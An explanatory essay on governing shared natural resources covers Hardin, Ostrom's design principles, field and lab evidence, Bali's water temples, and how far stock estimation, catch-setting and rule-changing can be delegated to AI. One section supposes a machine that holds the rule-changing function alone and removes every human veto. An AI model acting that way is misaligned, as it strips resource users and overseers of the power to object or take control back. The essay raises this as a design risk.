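# Using Advanced AI to Manage Shared Natural Resources, and the Risks of Delegating Their Governance

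## Shared resources and what can be delegated to a machine

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Examples include ocean fisheries, groundwater basins, grazing land and irrigation systems. A user may be a person, a firm or a country. People who share such a resource need some way to decide who takes how much, and the users themselves, private owners or governments have usually made that decision. Computer programs now do parts of this work, and some writers propose that highly capable AI should do much more of it.

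### What sets a common pool apart

Each half of the definition separates common-pool resources from a more familiar kind of good. Economists call a loaf of bread a private good because a shopkeeper can easily keep it from people who do not pay, and once somebody eats it, nobody else can. A weather forecast is a public good because it is hard to keep from anyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A fishery is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out, as with the forecast, but the fish can be used up, as with the bread.

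The political scientist Margaret McKean argues that many supposed public goods, such as air, water, roads and bridges, are common-pool resources like fisheries, because they get crowded or wear out with use. The main difficulty with a pure public good is getting somebody to provide it. Common-pool resources share that difficulty and can also run out.

"Open access" describes the law and custom around a resource, not the resource itself. *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 review in *Science* by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, distinguishes four arrangements. Under open access, nobody enforces property rights. Under the other three, a group of users, an individual or firm, or a government has rights over the resource and can exclude others or regulate what they do. The same lake could pass through all four without any change in its fish stocks. Economists caused confusion for decades by using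 "common property" to mean open access. As McKean points out, common property is a right that a definite group shares and outsiders lack.

### Hardin's argument and its assumptions

The best-known account of how users ruin a shared resource is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, an essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) that is mainly about human population growth. Its central illustration, taken from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, is a pasture open to all, where each herdsman considers adding one more animal. The herdsman would keep all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1, but would share the damage from overgrazing with all the others, so his own loss would be only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, every other herdsman reasons the same way, and the pasture fails.

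Suppose an extra animal earns its owner *b* and does total damage *c*, spread evenly over *n* herdsmen. The owner gains whenever *b* is greater than *c/n*, but the herdsmen as a group lose whenever *c* is greater than *b*. So if the damage is between *b* and *nb*, the owner gains from adding the animal even though the group loses. This range widens as the number of herdsmen grows.

Hardin called this a problem with no technical solution, meaning that better natural science alone would not solve it. People would have to change the arrangement, either by turning the commons into private property or by keeping it public and rationing entry. Hardin endorsed only "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Because no statute can foresee every case, legislatures leave the details to bureaus, which led Hardin to ask who watches the watchers. Hardin called for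 "corrective feedbacks" to keep the custodians honest, a demand that applies equally when the custodian is a machine, but did not say what those feedbacks would be.

The economic theory behind the argument makes strong assumptions, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000) sets out in *Reformulating the Commons*. It assumes that anyone may use the resource, and that users are alike, know everything relevant and want short-term profit. They act independently, never talk to one another and don't try to change the rules. They own only what they harvest, and they sell it in a competitive market. Ostrom and colleagues write that the model also assumes users have no norms, whereas people who can identify one another are more likely than strangers to draw on trust and reputation and develop norms that limit use. The prediction of overuse does well where conditions are close to these assumptions,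 and Ostrom cites the collapse of the California sardine fishery among the cases that persuaded scholars of it. But field researchers have also found many groups of users who wrote and enforced their own rules. Thirty years after his essay, Hardin (1998) conceded in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that its biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged".

Computer experiments can deliberately build in most of these assumptions. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Leibo and colleagues had programs gather apples in a simulated orchard. Apples grew back faster when more of them remained nearby, and never grew back in a patch picked bare. Each program learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximise its own harvest. A program on its own learned to pick sustainably, but programs in a group learned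 to pick so fast that they stripped the orchard. At the low point, they gathered less than half as much as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

Harvests later recovered because the programs increasingly used a beam that could knock another program out of play for 25 steps, which left fewer of them harvesting at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one program out of twelve, that program took over a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest. The lone program's success suggests that the programs were skilled enough at harvesting, but as a group they had no way to limit the total harvest except by force.

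### A lake with five users

A simple example of the arithmetic is the lake that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses to test AI programs. The stock, the amount of fish in the lake at a given time, can never exceed 100 tons. Each month the users fish, and whatever they leave doubles, up to that limit. If the stock is *S* and the total catch is *H*, next month's stock is 2(*S* − *H*) or 100, whichever is smaller.

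The sustainable yield is the most that users can take in one period without lowering the stock at the start of the next. In this lake it is always half the stock. A full lake therefore yields 50 tons a month, so five users can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely.

Suppose one of the five takes 20 tons instead of 10. The total catch is then 60 tons, and the remaining 40 double to 80. The sustainable yield drops from 50 tons a month to 40, or from 10 tons each to 8. The offender immediately gains 10 tons. The group loses 10 tons a month for as long as the stock stays at 80, and the offender bears one fifth of that loss, 2 tons a month.

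The offender gains less than readers of Hardin's story might expect, because after five months the losses have cancelled the gain. Overfishing is worthwhile only for someone who values a ton of fish next month at less than five-sixths of a ton today. With more users, however, the losses take much longer to catch up. An extra catch of any size lowers the total monthly yield by that amount, so with equal shares the number of months before the losses match the gain equals the number of users. With 500 users, that is more than forty years. These figures also apply only if the other users limit their catch. Someone who expects them to take the fish anyway has little reason to leave any, and if all five take 20 tons, the lake is empty within the month.

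The users can repair the damage by taking only 30 tons in the second month, which leaves 50 tons in the lake and lets the stock recover. But somebody has to catch less, and no model of fish growth can determine who should. If the users split the cut evenly, each gets 6 tons instead of 10, so the four who kept to the rule give up 4 tons each and the offender still finishes 6 tons ahead. Even if the offender catches nothing that month, the others get only 7.5 tons each.

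What the users cannot do is carry on as before. If each simply goes back to the old fair share of 10 tons, the lake is empty in the fourth month:

| Month | Stock at start (tons) | Total catch | Left in the lake | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A harvest rule, a formula or policy that sets the permitted catch from data about the stock, avoids this outcome. "Take half of what is there" would have allowed 40 tons in the second month and kept the stock steady. But someone has to know how much is there. Ostrom and colleagues note that a forester can estimate the trees in a forest fairly easily, while migratory fish are much harder to assess.

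### Six functions and three degrees of delegation

Managing even this small lake involves six functions: measuring the stock, forecasting how it will respond to fishing, setting the total catch, dividing that total among the users, monitoring them and punishing violations, and changing the rules when they stop working. Real fisheries need the same things on a larger scale. In *Fisheries Management*, the opening chapter of a guidebook from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Kevern Cochrane uses a definition that covers gathering information, consultation, decision-making, allocation and enforcement. Cochrane also advises that the head of a fisheries authority generally should not have sole responsibility for receiving information, forming advice and making decisions, because the work needs several perspectives and the people with a legitimate interest should take part.

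Delegation means authorizing a person, body or machine to perform a governance task on others' behalf, and it comes in degrees. Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels for AI agents, from a user who directs every action to a user who can only watch and press an emergency off switch.

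Three degrees of delegation are enough for a shared resource. A machine advises when nothing happens until a person or body acts on its output. It decides subject to veto when its output takes effect unless a named person or body stops it in time. It decides alone when its output takes effect and nobody has the authority to stop that particular decision, even if somebody can still switch the whole system off.

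| Function | Machine advises | Machine decides subject to veto | Machine decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the stock | It offers an estimate, and scientists choose the official figure. | Its estimate becomes official unless a scientific panel rejects it. | Its estimate is the official figure, and nobody may substitute another. |
| Forecasting | It projects the stock under several possible catches, and officials judge which projection to trust. | Its projection stands unless the panel rejects it. | Its projection feeds straight into later decisions. |
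| Setting the total | It recommends a total catch, and a minister or council sets one. | Its total takes effect on a fixed date unless the council blocks it. | Its total binds everyone as soon as it appears. |
| Dividing the total | It suggests shares, and the users or their government settle them. | Its shares apply unless an assembly of users votes them down. | It assigns the shares, and users have no body that can reject them. |
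| Monitoring and punishing | It flags a suspicious catch, and an inspector investigates. | It issues a fine that an officer can cancel before payment falls due. | It detects, fines and suspends without human review. |
| Changing the rules | It drafts amendments, and the users adopt or ignore them. | Its amendment becomes a rule unless the users block it. | It rewrites the rules, including any about who may overrule it. |

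The rows differ in whether later evidence can reveal a mistake. Surveys and catches can show that an estimate or a forecast was wrong, but no such evidence can show that a division of the catch was wrong, because people disagree about whether to base it on past use, need, equal shares, or the highest bid. Setting the total catch falls between these cases. Biology determines the sustainable yield, but how close to it a fishery should run depends on how much risk people will accept, and on how they weigh income against jobs and both against the health of the ecosystem. Cochrane observes that these goals conflict and that people have to agree on the trade-offs before a manager can pursue them.

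The functions also depend on each other, so delegating a seemingly minor one can hand over a more important one too. Suppose the lake's users adopt "take half the stock" as a binding rule and let a machine alone measure the stock. In practice, the machine then also sets the total catch. If it reports 100 tons when the lake holds 80, the users will take 50, as the rule allows, and the stock will fall to 60. People also fight over stock estimates, and Ostrom and colleagues warn that disagreements about the state of a resource can serve as cover for policies that favor some users at others' expense. Of the six functions, changing the rules deserves the most caution, because a machine that holds that function alone could remove every veto in the rest of the table.

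A veto protects people only if somebody uses it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as open problems how to keep users from drifting into meaningless approvals at the level where an agent merely asks for approval, and what happens after somebody presses the off switch at the level where that is the only control. The second problem is serious for a fishery, because the fleet will want a catch limit the next morning and the officials who once knew how to set one may have left. A commons adds another difficulty. Feng and colleagues define their levels by the role of a single user, but a fishery has many, so it matters whether the largest fleet or a village assembly holds the veto.

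The more ambitious proposals for using AI to manage shared resources are of two kinds. One would put a whole resource under the control of a single superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person or human institution at nearly all cognitive tasks. The other would give each user an AI agent to bargain with the other users' agents over who takes what. For both kinds, and for the simpler systems already in use, people have to decide which of the six functions they can safely delegate to a machine, to what degree, and on what terms, so that those affected by its decisions can object to them and take the power back.

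## What field studies and experiments say keeps a commons going

Some communities have run a shared resource for centuries with little outside management. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared several of them with groups that failed and identified eight institutional features, which she called design principles. Other researchers have since checked these principles against dozens more cases and tested parts of them in experiments.

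### Water in Valencia, fish in Alanya

The farmland around the Spanish city of Valencia gets little rain and depends on the Turia River, which feeds eight main canals. Irrigators on two of the canals wrote down their regulations in 1435, and some of the rules were already much older. When the river is low, as it usually is, water passes down each canal in a fixed order. Each farmer in turn opens the gate and takes as much as the crops need, without wasting any. A farmer who isn't ready waits for the next round. In a serious drought, officials limit the turns and put the neediest crops first.

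Farmers on each of seven canals elect an official, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal. The syndics meet as a water court outside the cathedral every Thursday morning. They hear disputes in public, without lawyers, and decide at once. The syndic whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision.

Stealing water in a dry spell could save a season's crop, yet farmers seem to have done it rarely. Two surviving books of fines from Castellón, which had a similar system, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. The fines were a few pennies at most. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators had about 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, and that about 200 thefts were recorded, or 0.8% of those opportunities. Even if the guards missed three out of four thefts, the true rate would be only about 3%.

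In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a system for sharing them. Each September the fishers list the usable sites, spaced so that nets at one do not block the fish from reaching the next, and draw lots for where each boat starts. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, which gives them all an equal chance at the migrating fish. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early and has the most reason to object if someone else tries to take it. The fishers have settled the few violations in the local coffeehouse. Officials could hardly have mapped the sites themselves, because the map depends on knowing how nets in one place affect the catch in another.

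### The eight principles

Ostrom's group began by looking for particular rules that worked everywhere, and found none. In the Japanese villages she studied, rights to the commons belonged to households. In Valencia they came with the land, and in the Philippines with a share in an irrigation society. What the lasting systems had in common was the way users made and enforced their rules, whatever the rules were. Ostrom lists these features:

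1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. In the Swiss village of Törbel, articles signed in 1483 denied outsiders any right to the common pasture merely because they had bought land in the village.
2. Rules that fit the place, with benefits that match contributions. Under a Törbel rule of 1517, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. In a federation of nine Philippine irrigation societies, the three that supplied 48% of the labor and materials received 55% of the water, and the three that supplied 22% received 20%.
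3. Collective choice: most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. All of Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes.
4. Monitoring by the users themselves, or by people who answer to them. Most of the Japanese villages hired "detectives", who patrolled the common land on horseback in pairs.
5. Graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that start small and grow with repeated or serious violations. A Japanese villager who broke a rule occasionally might owe the detective some cash or sake. More serious offenders could lose their tools and horses until they paid a fine, and in extreme cases the village banished them.
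6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes, such as Valencia's Thursday court.
7. A recognized right to organize: governments do not challenge the users' authority to make their own rules. Alanya's fishers deposit their list of sites with the mayor and the local police every year, and national law gives cooperatives some authority over "local arrangements".
8. Nested organizations, for commons that form part of a larger system. Each of the nine Philippine societies looks after its own ditches, while the federation rebuilds the dam that they share, which the river destroys every year.

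These features reinforce one another. Ostrom borrows the idea of "quasi-voluntary" compliance from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who used it to explain why people pay taxes. Most pay without being forced, as long as they believe that others are paying too and that cheats get caught. Users of a commons make a similar conditional promise, which Ostrom sums up as "I will if you will". Monitoring lets them see whether others are keeping it. An irrigator who watches a neighbor's gate protects their own turn at the water and learns whether it still makes sense to obey the rules.

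This also helps explain why small fines can be enough. An occasional offender learns from a small fine that somebody was watching, while a heavy one might embitter a farmer who broke a rule once in desperation. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a detective once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on the closed commons. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. The village fined them, but had them give money to the school instead of the usual sake.

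### Why Ostrom refused to offer a recipe

Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to claim that they were necessary for success. But among her cases, the robust systems had every principle that applied to them, and none of the failures had more than three. She classed Alanya's ingenious system as fragile because nothing limited the number of boats and the fishers had no regular forum for revising their rules.

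The principles also give little guidance on what to do in a particular place. Two Spanish irrigation districts both have rules that fit local conditions, but one gives farmers timed turns and the other, Alicante, auctions its water. The auction suits Alicante because a dam there lets farmers know roughly how much water an hour's flow will bring. Ostrom thought the systems had lasted partly because their rules differed.

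Ostrom mainly argued against the belief that one remedy, whether state control or private property, would save every commons. She cites village forests in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, where governments took over on the theory that villagers could not manage them. In some of these countries, the state hired too few foresters to enforce its rules and paid them so little that many took bribes. Villagers who had once restricted cutting lost the power to do so, and the forests became open to anyone. Ostrom also did not think self-government always worked. Herders can misjudge how many animals a pasture will feed, and their monitoring can break down.

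### Tests on larger sets of cases

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 studies that bore on the principles. From the more detailed ones they took 77 cases and recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles were present. They split three of the principles in two, which makes eleven conditions. Many case studies did not mention every condition, so the totals differ from row to row:

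| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Somebody monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
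| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government accepts the right to organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested organizations | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every condition is associated with success, though for nested organizations the association falls just short of statistical significance. The two monitoring rows show that ten communities failed even though somebody was monitoring, but only one failed where the monitors were users or answered to them. In a slightly earlier review of 33 cases published by other scholars, Ostrom found strong or moderate support for the principles in three-quarters of them.

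This table treats each condition separately, but in practice they occur together. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, therefore recoded 69 of the same cases, covering irrigation, fishing and forestry, and looked at combinations. They also used a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. The 39 cases that succeeded by that standard had 8.7 of the eleven conditions on average, and the others had 4.3. Among communities with fewer than six conditions, 30% of the irrigation systems succeeded, 20% of the forests and none of the fisheries. Among those with more than nine, the figures were 86%, 83% and 100%.

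No single condition was enough. For all three kinds of resource, the pair that best separated success from failure was rules that fit local circumstances and benefits in proportion to contributions. Clear rules on who may take part were especially important where the resource moves around, as tuna do, while monitoring and graduated sanctions mattered more for forests and canals. Baggio and colleagues warn against treating any of these combinations as a cure-all. Only 27 of their cases had information on every condition, and few of those were fisheries.

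### What happens when people can talk

Case studies can show that groups whose members talk to each other tend to succeed, but a laboratory experiment can show what happens when the same people in the same situation gain or lose the chance to talk. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave volunteers tokens to invest in either a safe option or a shared fund whose returns fell as the group put more into it. Each player gained by investing more in the fund, but the group as a whole lost. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim that promises without a sword to enforce them are only words.

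Groups that could talk earned considerably more than groups that could not, even though nothing held the players to what they promised. Hobbes's view predicts that talk should make no difference under those conditions. Letting players pay to fine one another was much less useful on its own, because they used the fines freely and the cost of fining used up the gains. Groups that talked, agreed on a plan and then chose their own system of fines did best. Later laboratory work supports the value of both talking and fines. *The Mode of Communication as a Driver of Sustainable and Equitable Asymmetric Common Pool Resource Use* describes the effect of communication as robust, and finds good evidence that the power to punish free riders raises contributions.

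In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000), Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar game in rural Colombian villages. Villagers decided how much time to spend collecting firewood from a forest, knowing that heavy collection would damage the local water supply. Some groups could talk between rounds, while others faced a limit imposed from outside, with occasional inspections and a fine for anyone caught exceeding it. The groups that talked did better than the groups under the weakly enforced limit, whose members increasingly acted in their own interest.

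Economists call this effect, in which an outside rule or payment weakens people's existing motives for restraint, crowding out. Suppose a villager could gain 10 coins by breaking a custom, but avoiding the shame is worth 12, so the villager complies. An agency then introduces a fine of 60 coins and catches one violation in twenty, which makes the expected fine 3 coins. If the villager comes to see enforcement as the agency's business, and the shame shrinks to 5, the total deterrent falls from 12 coins to 8, and the villager gains by breaking the rule. A fine of 200 coins would have worked even with the shame reduced, since the expected fine would be 10 and the total 15. The danger is therefore greatest when an outside authority announces a rule and then enforces it weakly, as governments did in the forests that Ostrom described.

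Outside involvement does not always have this effect. Tara Slough and colleagues (2021), working through the research network EGAP, helped introduce community monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with others that did not get it. Leaver and Lisiecki's *Round Up* lists the six countries as Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The resource in each country was either water or forest. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* reports that the communities with monitoring used less of the resource, knew more about its management and were more satisfied with it. The effects were modest, but random assignment makes it much harder to attribute them to healthier communities choosing to monitor. Outsiders supplied the idea and community members did the monitoring, which may be why it did not crowd out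 their own efforts.

An institution can improve without the resource recovering. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) describes a randomized trial on Namibia's communal rangelands, where a four-year program supported communities in managing grazing and cattle together. Eight of thirteen measures of social life and behavior improved substantially, and the gains lasted. The condition of the range, the productivity of the cattle and household finances did not improve, and on some measures they got worse. The researchers suspect that the communities could not control grazing well enough for the grass to recover.

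### Objections to the evidence

Ostrom picked her oldest systems because they had survived. Inferring from them what makes a commons last is risky, since groups that vanished early may have had the same features. Her comparison with failures helps, as does the larger collection of cases, which includes many failures. But nearly all of this evidence comes from published fieldwork, and researchers may prefer to study places with institutions worth describing. Coding the cases also takes judgment, and Baggio and colleagues found enough disagreement with the earlier coding to call for better guidelines. Cox and colleagues found that studies that set out to evaluate the principles were no more favorable to them than studies that never mentioned them, which gives no sign that researchers found the principles because they were looking for them.

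It is harder to tell cause from effect. People who trust each other may find it easier both to hold assemblies and to spare their forest, in which case the assemblies explain less of the result. Causation may also sometimes run backward. Agrawal and Chhatre, in a study of 95 community-managed forests in India that Cox and colleagues discuss, found that forests with guards were in worse condition. They attributed this to villages hiring guards when the forest is already in trouble. The field experiments largely solve this problem for monitoring, but no one has randomly assigned villages to centuries of self-government, so the case for the whole set of principles rests on comparisons.

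Critics have also questioned whether the principles describe real communities. In parts of the Sahel, herding groups share overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed, so a sharp boundary could do harm. A few powerful families may make the decisions even where there is a formal assembly. This worry has some basis in Ostrom's own cases. In Alicante, a farmer had to own 1.8 hectares to vote in the irrigators' general assembly, yet 63% of the farms there were smaller than one hectare. Ostrom still credited Alicante with collective choice and rated it robust. She was trying to explain why arrangements last, and they can last for centuries without giving everyone a say.

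Scale is probably the most serious limit. Each of Ostrom's cases lay within a single country, and the largest had about 15,000 users. The users in the oldest systems had similar wealth, skills and backgrounds, and expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. *Governing the Commons* does not show that the same methods would work among fishing companies from a dozen countries.

Larger resources need what political scientists call polycentric governance, in which several bodies at different levels each have some independent authority. Ostrom's best example is the groundwater under Los Angeles. California law based water rights partly on how much each company had pumped and for how long, so a company that pumped less could end up with smaller rights. Falling water levels threatened to draw seawater into the basins. In three of them, the pumpers formed associations, went to court, negotiated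 limits on what each could take and helped to create public water districts. Water users in the Mojave Desert had access to much the same courts and laws but failed to stop overuse, so polycentric governance does not guarantee success.

Links to higher levels of government matter even for small groups. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009) found in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* that community management of a fishery becomes more fragile without these links. When a resource crosses borders, there may be no higher government to link to. Countries can sign a treaty and set up a commission, but no court like California's can compel a country that doesn't join. The principle that governments should respect the users' rules is also less helpful when the users are governments.

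### Information and authority

Several of the principles require knowing where the resource ends, how much of it is left, how much each user took and how much work each one contributed. Machines could supply much of this information, probably more cheaply than guards on horseback. Other principles depend on who has authority. Somebody must decide who counts as a member, who may change the rules, who can dismiss a monitor and who hears an appeal, and a better estimate of the stock does not settle those questions.

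A camera on every boat would meet the condition that somebody monitors. The condition that monitors answer to the users has the stronger record, and whether the cameras would meet it depends on who controls the footage, who can correct a mistake and who can replace the system. In Valencia, farmers can watch the officials who patrol the canals and challenge them before the water court on Thursdays, and a syndic who lets the officials treat people unfairly may lose the job.

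The information also has to reach the people who need it. If only an agency sees the records, an irrigator still can't tell whether the neighbors are keeping to their agreement. Even officials may not use what they collect. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring of the Environment* includes a picture of wildlife reports rotting at a national park headquarters in Ghana, and says that such reports went unused in many areas. How people come to share information can also matter. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which one voluntary arrangement could lead to lower extraction than compulsory sharing did.

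Better information can help people divide a resource more productively, but a new division may also change how much work they owe. In the Philippine federation, some of the societies farthest down the canals grow only one crop a year, while those upstream can grow two. Robert Siy, whose fieldwork Ostrom draws on, showed that moving water downstream would raise the harvest there without reducing it upstream. A computer could easily find this improvement. But a society that receives more water may owe more days of work on the dam, and its members already owe an average of 39 days a year. When Siy asked the irrigators about their main problems, 65% named the yearly damage to the dam, and nobody complained about how they shared the water.

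## Bali's water temples and the planners who overrode them

Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali had been setting their own planting and irrigation schedules for centuries when the government took over the scheduling in the 1970s. Harvests rose at first. Then pests and water shortages ruined much of the crop, and the farmers went back to planning together. Researchers have since used computer models to work out what the old schedules achieved, though they still argue about who ran the system and why it worked.

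### Subaks, temples and a shared calendar

Balinese farmers who draw water from the same source belong to an association called a subak. According to *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, a subak has 50 to 400 farmers and covers from 4 to more than 800 hectares. The members elect a head and agree on irrigation schedules at their meetings.

Subaks that share water also meet at a temple. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the economist John Miller describe one such group in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (2004). At Manuaba, ten subaks irrigate 350 hectares from a single weir, a low barrier that diverts river water into canals. Two temples each serve one block of terraces, and both congregations belong to a third temple, where representatives of all ten subaks meet once a year to settle the planting calendar. The farmers, rather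 than the priests who perform the rituals, make the decisions. Manuaba is an example of what Ostrom called nested organizations.

The calendar has to balance water against pests. Rice needs the most water at the start of a planting cycle, when farmers soak the dry fields, so demand for water peaks if they all plant at once. If they plant at different times, insects and rats can move from a harvested field to one where rice is still growing. Planting together leaves a wide area bare at once, which starves the pests. Lansing and Miller put pest losses at about 1% where farmers harvest together and 50% or more where they crop continually. A good calendar therefore has neighbors plant together over an area large enough to starve the pests, while groups elsewhere plant at other times.

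This still doesn't explain why farmers at the top of a canal, who could take all the water they want, would share it. Lansing and Miller explain this with a game between two farmers, one upstream of the other. Each chooses one of two planting dates, and an undamaged harvest is worth 1. If they choose the same date, water runs short and the downstream farmer loses δ. If they choose different dates, pests reduce each harvest by ρ. Their total harvest is 2 − δ if they plant together and 2 − 2ρ if they don't, so planting together yields more in total whenever ρ is more than half of δ. But the water shortage reduces only the downstream farmer's harvest, so that farmer will agree to plant together only if ρ is at least as large as δ.

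Suppose a full harvest is 1, the water shortage would reduce it by 0.4, and pests would reduce it by 0.3. Planting together gives the upstream farmer 1 and the downstream farmer 0.6, while planting apart gives them 0.7 each. The downstream farmer therefore prefers to plant apart, although the pair would then harvest 1.4 instead of 1.6. If the upstream farmer gives up enough water to split the shortage evenly, each harvests 0.8, and both do better than they would planting apart. On this account, upstream farmers share water because they need their neighbors' help against pests.

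Lansing and Miller checked the assumption by asking 150 farmers whether pests or water shortages were worse. In three pairs of neighboring subaks, the farmers upstream worried more about pests and those downstream more about water. Videotapes of the monthly meetings between subak heads also fit the theory. The heads synchronized planting more widely in years when pests were bad and split into smaller groups when the rains were light.

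### Planting as often as possible

The Green Revolution was an international drive to raise harvests with new crop varieties, fertilizers and pesticides. On the advice of Asian Development Bank consultants, the government legally required Balinese farmers to grow two or three crops of the new rice a year. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) reports that the subaks had to give up the right to set their own irrigation schedules and that officials told each farmer to plant as often as possible. By 1977, farmers had planted the new rice on 70% of southern Bali's terraces.

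Within two years, agricultural and irrigation workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". Plant breeders introduced a rice variety that resisted the brown planthopper, but a virus called tungro soon overwhelmed it. The next variety resisted tungro but fell to a fungus. Output dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly the whole crop. Farmers remember the period as *poso*, a time of hunger and failed harvests. In 1985 the public works department in Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district, blamed continuous planting where water was plentiful and uncoordinated planting where it was scarce.

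Several groups of farmers asked to go back to the old system. *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, reports that experts at the Bali Irrigation Project, the bank's engineering scheme, attributed the requests to religious conservatism or dislike of change. Official reports had described the temples as a "rice cult". The farmers eventually resumed synchronized planting on their own, and harvests began to recover, as the bank's evaluators acknowledged in 1992. The government now supports the temples' role in pest control.

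The project gave farmers no way to overturn its schedule. They could bring the old one back because the subaks still existed and the farmers had kept holding the temple ceremonies, so people who knew how to agree on a calendar were still meeting.

The episode is weaker evidence about schedules than it first appears, because the government changed the rice, the chemicals, the number of crops and the timing at once, and the new varieties were more vulnerable to pests. Researchers can use a model to test the effect of changing the timing alone.

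### What the simulated farmers copy

Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer published such a model in 1993. It covers 172 subaks along the Oos and Petanu rivers and calculates rainfall, river flow, crop growth and the spread of pests. When they tested it on two harvests from 1989, the correlation between predicted and actual yields was about 0.9.

They first imposed seven schedules, ranging from one calendar for the whole watershed to a separate one for each subak. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 newspaper article reprinted by the International Water Management Institute, reports that when every subak planted independently, pests eventually destroyed up to 100% of the crop. A single calendar kept pests down but meant that all the subaks needed water at the same time. The temples' groupings, which fall between these extremes, gave the highest yields with both the traditional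 rice and the new varieties.

Lansing and Kremer then let each simulated subak choose its own planting schedule, starting from a random one. At the end of each year, it compared its harvest with those of its four closest neighbors and, if any had done better, copied the best one's schedule for the next year. The subaks used no other information about the watershed. Within ten simulated years, they stopped switching schedules. Average yields had risen from 4.9 to 8.6 tons per hectare, and the map of schedules looked much like the one the temples used.

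The model's outcome depends on its assumptions about pests and how subaks make decisions. When Lansing and Miller reran it with low pest damage, only a few adjacent subaks coordinated, but at realistic levels, large coordinated blocks formed along the rivers.

The 2017 model is simpler and more abstract. Lansing and colleagues placed 10,000 farms on a square grid and gave each one of four planting schedules at random. A farm's harvest is

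H = 5 − a/(0.1 + p) − b·w

where *p* is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, *w* is the share of all farms on it, and *a* and *b* set how much damage pests and water shortages do. More neighbors on the same schedule means fewer pests, while more farms on it anywhere means less water for each. After every cycle, each farmer copies whichever of the four nearest neighbors had the best harvest, and a small fraction of farms switch at random.

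In the main simulation *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 9.6. The formula then gives these harvests for three simple cases:

| Planting pattern | Pest loss | Water loss | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four schedules scattered evenly | 1.43 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Four schedules, each in one large block | 0.45 | 2.40 | 2.15 |
| One schedule everywhere | 0.45 | 9.60 | −5.05 |

A negative harvest means the crop fails. The second row is an upper limit because it excludes the extra pest damage where blocks meet.

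The simulated farms quickly form irregular patches that plant together, and average harvests come close to their peak within ten cycles, or five years at two crops a year. Copying the majority of one's neighbors works nearly as well as copying the most successful one. Copying a random neighbor works less well, and copying the minority doesn't help.

Lansing and colleagues compared these patches with satellite images of six rice-growing regions. In both, small patches are common and large ones rare, and the number of patches above a given size falls by about half each time that size doubles. The resemblance is suggestive, but Lansing and colleagues acknowledge that many natural processes produce this kind of pattern. Milikich (2023), in *Utilizing Remote Sensing to Analyze Land Usage and Rice Planting Patterns*, calls the model "not entirely conclusive" and proposes using radar to follow the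 planting cycle.

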